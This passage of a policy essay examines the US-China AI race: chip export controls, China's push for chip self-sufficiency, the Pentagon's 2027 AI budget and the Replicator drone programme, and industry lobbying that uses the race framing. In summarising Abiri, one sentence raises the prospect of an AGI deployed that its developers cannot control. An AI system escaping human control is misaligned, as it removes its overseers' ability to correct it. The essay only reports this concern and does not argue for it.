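Triolo also fears that the controls could start a war. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan that China could not buy, it might launch a preventive attack on the island. This fear is hard to reconcile with his argument that controls cannot stop Chinese companies from keeping up. If the controls fail to slow China, they should not make it desperate, though they could still convince Chinese leaders that Washington is hostile.

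### China's search for substitutes

Since the controls began, Huawei has tried to remove American parts and software from every stage of its chip production. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies aiming for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency, according to The Cipher Brief. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produced 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without the most advanced printing machines, according to CSIS. It printed each fine pattern as several coarser ones laid on top of one another, which is slower and wastes more chips. CSIS also reports an unconfirmed Huawei prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML makes, with volume production planned for 2027.

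China might have done all this without American controls. It adopted a national plan to lead in semiconductors in 2014, and an earlier American ban nearly destroyed ZTE in 2018. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and brought in private companies that would have preferred to buy from Nvidia. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, even though China was short of chips. The government evidently prefers delay to dependence on American suppliers, which weakens any future threat to cut off sales.

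### Rare earths and deterrence against Washington

China has also retaliated. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and sensors, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Biden administration still issued the AI Diffusion Rule a month later. Buyers need only small amounts of the metals and could get some through other countries.

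The rare-earth restrictions of 2025 had more effect. Triolo expected that year that they would stop production at electric carmakers and other companies, and that costs would mount over the following months. Washington made concessions in the June and autumn truces.

Those concessions were a success for compellence. It is less certain that the threat also works as deterrence by punishment, which would require it to prevent new controls. Suppose a new chip control is worth 30 to Washington, a rare-earth cut-off would do 60 in damage, and officials think a cut-off is 70 per cent likely if they issue the control. The control's expected value is then 30 − 42 = −12, so they do not issue it. If stockpiles and new suppliers halve the damage, the expected value rises to 30 − 21 = 9, and they issue it.

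The sequence of events is roughly consistent with a threat from Beijing having led Washington to ease its controls. After the autumn truce, Washington loosened the rules on the H200, and a remote-access rule that had overwhelming support in the House in January did not appear until November. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* calls it long-awaited. But rules are often late for routine reasons, and Kahl explains the H200 decision as an attempt to earn revenue and keep China using American technology, goals the administration might have had without any threat from Beijing.

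The timing of the November rule suggests that the threat of Chinese retaliation had lost some force. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The treasury secretary is one of the main negotiators with China, so they must have considered how Beijing would react, and they may have judged that it would not risk the truce over the rule. Domestic pressure is another possible explanation. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg, which linked the rule to scrutiny of exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia.

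China's threat of punishment was clearer than that of the United States. This helps explain why China, with a tenth of the world's AI compute, could force changes in American policy, while the United States, with 70 per cent, has changed Chinese policy little.

### More than one race

Kahl divides AI competition into separate contests to develop the best models, control computing infrastructure, spread technology and standards abroad, and build AI into machines, factories and armed forces. He rejects the idea of a single race with one winner, because a country can lead in one contest and trail in another. The United States leads in the first two, but China could win much of the rest with models that are slightly worse and much cheaper. Kahl expects an uneven division between the two powers, which he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity. He and Mitre had earlier counted five races in *Winning the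 AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, with separate ones for using AI in the economy and in national security organisations.

The evidence on prices partly supports him. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, and at best it cost less than half as much. There is no equally good measure of which country uses AI more. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many of those robots repeat one fixed movement and contain little AI. But the figures do show that China has more factories ready to use it, while American companies have the advantage in software and cloud services.

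If Kahl is right, the general claim that "an AI lead deters" has no clear meaning. A lead in models and data centres would matter most for cyber operations and intelligence. An invasion of Taiwan would depend more on drones, missiles and the factories that replace them, and those are among the contests China may win. A Chinese general could accept that America had better models and still expect China to have more drones in the third month of a war.

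Kahl's contests may be less separate than he suggests. If the best models take over most research and engineering, a lead in models could produce better robots and weapons, though this would take time because factories would still have to be built. Kahl also worries that selling H200s to China will help it in the contests where it is already strong, so his argument does not support giving up the controls.

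### Chinese military conduct

None of this evidence shows that the controls have changed what China's armed forces do. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 1,700 flights by Chinese military aircraft into the island's air defence zone in 2022, about as many in 2023, and about 3,000 in 2024. China also held large exercises around Taiwan every year from 2022 to 2025. If the American lead in AI was supposed to make Beijing more cautious, it had no visible effect on this kind of pressure.

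It would be just as wrong to blame the controls for the increase. In 2024 Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing detests, and China began that May's exercise three days after he took office. China has also been buying aircraft and training more pilots for decades. Flights also don't measure the risk of an invasion, which is what Washington most wants to deter. China has not invaded Taiwan since the controls began, but that doesn't show that they deterred it, because it had not invaded in the 70 years before them either.

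The controls might have limited what the Chinese armed forces can do, even if they have not changed how those forces behave. Triolo thinks this is unlikely, because the companies that build China's best models are civilian and have few or no military links. SCSP disagrees in part. It lists documented state uses of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. Much military AI needs fairly little computing power. A drone can recognise a tank using a cheap chip, and a staff officer can use a model whose weights are free to download. Large data centres matter more for cyberattacks and weapons design, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much the controls have set back either.

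## What the race argument has justified at home

Washington's chip controls are aimed at China. At home, officials and companies have used the AI race to argue for more military spending on AI and fewer rules for the companies that develop it. Critics say this misdirects money and attention. If they are right, that is a reason against putting AI at the centre of great-power strategy, even if a lead in AI does deter rivals.

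### What the Pentagon asked for

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the Department of War in the 2027 budget year, 44 per cent more than the year before. According to the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), $58.5 billion would go to AI and the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Of that, $46 billion is for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres. The stated aim is "to win the AI arms race".

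| Purpose | Request for 2027 | Share of the whole request | Part that depends on one-time money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks | $58.5bn | 4.0% | at least $46.0bn |
| Drones and other autonomous systems | $54.0bn | 3.7% | $39.2bn |
| Critical munitions | $52.9bn | 3.6% | about $47bn |
| Ships and submarines | $87.2bn | 6.0% | up to $7.7bn |
| Basic research | $2.1bn | 0.1% | not listed |

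The AI request is slightly larger than the munitions request and 28 times the request for basic research. But the department plans to spend the Arsenal money over several years. Over four years, that would be $11.5 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of the budget. The munitions money also starts contracts that run for several years, so neither figure represents a single year's spending. The administration also asked for more of almost everything, which makes it hard to name a weapon that has lost funding to AI.

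The department also wants the Arsenal to reduce waste. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) says the department's AI chips sit in disconnected clusters, which different offices bought as they needed them, and argues that shared data centres would be less wasteful. That could be true even if China had no AI programme. The same document requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The public description is one sentence about accelerating "disruptive capabilities", and the details are classified.

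The request fits the White House's theory worst on research. If technological pre-eminence is supposed to prevent war in the long term, somebody has to fund the discoveries behind the next generation of technology. But the department would cut basic research from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion and applied research from $7.9 billion to $6.1 billion. Part of the fall is less serious than it looks, because one-time money in 2026 let the department start some projects early.

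CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that companies will not fill the gap, since they rarely pay for research with no foreseeable commercial use. Its example is the atomic clock, which grew out of physics research funded by civilian agencies and later made satellite navigation possible. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) is more hopeful, because defence start-ups and technology companies now spend more of their own money on research. Both articles put the cut in basic research at $3 billion or more, which exceeds the entire basic research budget in the department's own table, so the official figures are the safer guide. Even on those figures, cutting basic research is a strange choice for a government that expected science to keep the peace for decades.

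### Money that may never arrive

The whole Arsenal depends on an extra $350 billion that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some budget bills by a simple majority. President Trump renewed his call for the money on 12 November, and Hegseth called $350 billion the minimum (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026). A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation*, 2026). Without the extra money, the AI request shrinks from $58.5 billion to $12.5 billion at most.

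Most of the munitions money was in the same uncertain package. In the draft bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, senators move nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the ordinary budget. New munitions contracts account for about $41 billion, the Golden Dome missile shield for $9.4 billion and F-35 fighters for $5.7 billion. That leaves roughly $13 billion for everything else, so the senators can have moved no more than a fraction of the Arsenal's funding.

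Congressional committees have also offered far less for drones than the administration requested. The administration wanted to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests and buys autonomous weapons, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee offered it $1 billion, and the Senate committee offered an additional $3 billion. These draft figures may change in the final law.

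The senators explain their preference in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. American military operations in 2026 had shown how low the country's munitions stocks were. The senators also distrust one-time money, because the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier package almost a year after Congress passed it. Factories expand when they expect orders every year, which a single large payment does not guarantee.

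If the extra money does not come through, AI and autonomy could start to displace other weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department would then have to decide how many "exquisite" (expensive and highly capable) weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). This is one of the few statements in which an official describes the matter as a trade-off, as a critic of misallocation would want officials to do.

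### What Replicator delivered

A large budget deters only if it produces forces an enemy would have to fight. The best public test so far is Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. She wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles by fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon asked for or obtained about $1 billion for it over three budget years.

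Replicator had apparently fielded hundreds of drones by its deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes that figure to one former defence official. The Washington Times (2025) also reports hundreds and adds that the exact number is classified. Officials defending the programme told MeriTalk that they had delivered hundreds and put thousands more on contract. The three accounts agree, but they may rely on some of the same people. For comparison, outside observers estimate that Ukraine has used as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month.

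The Department of War Office of Inspector General examined whether the chosen systems could meet American forces' needs in the Indo-Pacific. That is the right question, since a drone that works over a trench in Ukraine may not have the range to reach the Taiwan Strait. But its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) is classified, and there is no redacted version.

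Supporters say Replicator's main value was in teaching the Pentagon to buy new weapons quickly. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Sherman, draws lessons for reform from it, though Hicks is hardly a neutral judge. The supporters may well be right, and faster buying would be worth something, but it would do little for deterrence in the meantime. Hicks had planned to reveal details when the department chose, so Chinese officers had to guess how many drones there were, while American newspapers reported that there were not many.

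The department has since replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). It asked for more than 50 times Replicator's funding, although Replicator seems to have missed its target. In the navy's part of this work, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nobody managed the robotic systems as a whole and that, without quick action, the navy might not meet the fleet's urgent needs.

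None of this proves that the money would do more good if spent on ships. The Pentagon plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion in its costliest weapons, and the GAO's 2026 review of them found persistent trouble meeting goals for schedule and capability. It is therefore unfair to compare a disappointing drone programme with a hypothetical frigate that arrives on time.

### What would count as misallocation

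To show that AI spending is a mistake, critics need to name something else that would deter more for the same money. Anti-ship missiles are the obvious candidate, because an invasion force would have to cross about 100 miles of water to reach Taiwan. The Pentagon has requested $236 million for 45 long-range anti-ship missiles for the air force, or about $5.2 million each. At that price, the Arsenal's $46 billion would buy about 8,800 missiles.

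But the 45 missiles would bring the air force's purchase for the year to 318, which the department gives as the annual maximum. At that rate, buying 8,800 would take about 28 years. The realistic alternative to the Arsenal is therefore to buy some missiles now and spend heavily on factories, rocket motors and trained workers, which would deter an invasion only later. The administration has asked for much of that as well.

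The comparison also assumes that AI and missiles are substitutes. If a defender has 1,000 missiles and 30 per cent of them hit a ship, it gets 300 hits. Better targeting software that raises the rate to 45 per cent would add 150 hits. Getting those hits without the software would take 500 more missiles, at a cost of about $2.6 billion, so the software is worth buying at any lower price. With only 200 missiles, the same software adds 30 hits and is worth about $520 million. Small munitions stocks therefore make military AI less valuable, which may be the best argument for the senators' priorities.

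The Arsenal is harder to judge in this way than targeting software is. Supercomputers might help design weapons, break into networks or plan campaigns, and any of these could matter more than a few hundred missiles. The department promises an "enduring strategic advantage", which is too vague to compare with anything. It has asked for $2 billion to support Taiwan, the place whose invasion it most wants to deter, and that includes money to replace American equipment sent there. The request is less than a twentieth of the Arsenal's cost. This looks lopsided, although Taiwan also buys weapons with its own money and can absorb only so many.

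The department has cited the race to justify asking for a great deal of money, but it has not said publicly how winning would change an opponent's decision. The budgets do not establish that the money is misallocated.

### The companies' own money

American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres, far more than the Pentagon has requested for AI. This spending should be counted separately from the defence budget, because a company that borrows to build a data centre does not take money from weapons programmes. People sometimes add the two together to show how much the country is staking on the race. The spending harms defence mainly in indirect ways, because data centres compete with arms factories for electricity and electricians, and AI companies hire engineers who might otherwise have designed radars.

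The public could still end up paying for private misjudgements. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. If AI companies could not repay their debts, a government that had come to regard their data centres as part of its deterrent would find it hard to let them fail. Unlike missile submarines, such a deterrent could also weaken whenever lenders pulled back.

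### Dropping safeguards to go faster

The race argument can also lead a country to drop its safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, leaves aside whether the race is real and concludes that dropping safeguards would not deliver the security that its supporters promise.

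Abiri's first reason is that leads in AI are too short to matter much. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Even the eight-month lead that CAISI measured this spring is not long compared with the time it takes to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. But an eight-month lead would matter a great deal if automated research took off in that time. His argument is strongest if AI keeps spreading as it has so far.

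He also disputes that rules slow innovation. He points out that environmental standards did not kill the car industry, and credits them with creating Tesla and BYD. The analogy is weak because both companies also benefited from large subsidies, and carmakers had years to adapt. China offers better evidence, because since August 2023 its companies have generally had to submit chatbots to a security assessment and register them before offering them to the public, yet they have narrowed the gap with American companies. This shows that a country can catch up while requiring checks before release, but the Chinese rules deal largely with political content, and other kinds of checks could slow companies more.

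How much a rule reduces a country's lead depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and requires each new model to spend a month in safety tests before release. Its lead in released models falls to seven months and stays there, because developers can work on the next model during the tests. A rule that made all research 10 per cent slower would keep shrinking the lead by a month every ten months, and the whole lead would be gone in less than seven years.

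Abiri's last argument is that deregulation makes a country less secure. In the near term, he expects more cyberattacks and automated disinformation. Later, AI systems could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually developers might deploy an AGI they cannot control. The deregulation is "mutually assured" because each government drops its safeguards out of fear that the other will, and both become more vulnerable.

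If an American model helped terrorists spread a pathogen in Chicago, it would make no difference to the victims whether China had regulated its own models. For dangers like this, a government has a selfish reason to keep its rules even if its rival has none. An arms control treaty is different, because a country that disarms alone may be worse off.

Supporters of speed reply that delay is dangerous too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Cyber defence is probably the supporters' strongest example. If an American model that is very good at finding software flaws spends three months under review, and a foreign developer publishes the weights of a similar model after two, attackers get the tool a month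 before most American defenders do. Delay can also lead to deaths outside war, if AI would have found a treatment sooner.

The reply works against rules that hold everything back equally, but less well against rules that give banks, hospitals and power companies early access during the review, or that make developers guard their model weights against theft. Guarding the weights would help to preserve the lead. A rival's success also doesn't show that rules were to blame. After DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies. The order mainly required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. It is hard to see how that requirement would have let DeepSeek catch up.

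### What the public wants

In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of about 3,100 American adults chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The result is more believable because Schmidt's organisation usually argues for competing harder with China.

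But the question did not mention China. In the same survey, about four in five people thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of them evidently want both the rules and a US lead, and they did not have to choose.

The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The wording probably raised the first figure, since few people will tell a pollster that they want a technology developed before it is proven safe.

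An older experiment comes closer to testing the race framing. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had a polling company show 2,000 American adults different short articles about AI competition with China. One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another warned that an arms race could end in a catastrophic war. The respondents then said how strongly they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

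The article about staying ahead had little effect on support for either investment in military AI or cooperation. The article about war reduced support for investing more in military AI. Support for investment was also almost unrelated to support for cooperation, so people did not see the two as opposites. These results are mild evidence that calls to win the race persuade the public less than the people making them hope. However, both statements in the questionnaire mentioned an "AI arms race", so every participant had met the idea before answering. The experiment also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

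A new experiment could put Gallup's question to two random groups and add a sentence to one group's questionnaire saying that China was a few months behind. If the added sentence cut support for rules from 80 per cent to 75, the race argument would have little influence on voters, but if it cut support to 50, the argument would have a great deal.

Polls on this in China are much scarcer. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 per cent of its Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. People who like AI products may not support an AI race, and Chinese respondents have reason to be careful about contradicting their government.

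### Who promoted the race

If voters are lukewarm about racing, something else must explain why the idea succeeded in Washington. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI politics publication Transformer, attributes much of that success to technology companies. Their executives have used competition with China to argue for government contracts and against regulation since at least 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

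In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In its 2025 comments on the government's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which already had a $249 million Pentagon deal, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America "must win the AI war". Less than two months later he co-wrote the MAIM proposal, under which no country would be allowed to win the AI race.

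Leading the Future, a fund-raising group launched by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that it says would help China. Meta set up two such groups of its own. Andreessen Horowitz had earlier paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would let China take the lead.

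These sums measure the industry's effort rather than its results. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI rules warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. The race argument is useful in Washington but does not win every vote, so Samm Sacks of the think tank New America exaggerates when she tells Transformer that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

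The race argument has also been used to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports, arguing that China must not build powerful AI first. Nvidia wants to sell China more chips, arguing that America wins when the world uses American technology. Each company recommends the policy that suits its interests or its view of AI. Because the race argument can support either policy, it cannot settle the dispute, and officials who rely on it must be deciding on some other basis.

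Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed. The talk itself starts a security dilemma, in which each side hears the other describe AI as a contest for dominance, decides that being careful is too risky, and starts to behave as the other side feared. People who argue for caution or cooperation lose influence at home because they seem naive.

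There is a little evidence that American talk of a race has made it harder to argue for AI safety in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan, whose opening describes a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single remark, and showing that American rhetoric changed a decision would require records of Chinese policy debates. The rhetoric was also a response to China's stated ambitions. Transformer itself dates the alarm in Washington to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

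The critics have connections of their own. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to be called Open Philanthropy, which paid for some of the think-tank work that the article says shaped Biden's policy.

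Claims made by people with a financial interest need checking, but they may still be true. The British Admiralty's informant in the naval gun business stood to gain from the scare of 1909, but the early German contracts were real. Altman and Wang could likewise be right that China wants to lead in AI, but wrong about how close it is or what it would do with a lead. Tests like CAISI's can help show how close China is without relying on anyone who is selling something. Neither the tests nor the companies can show what Beijing would do with a lead.
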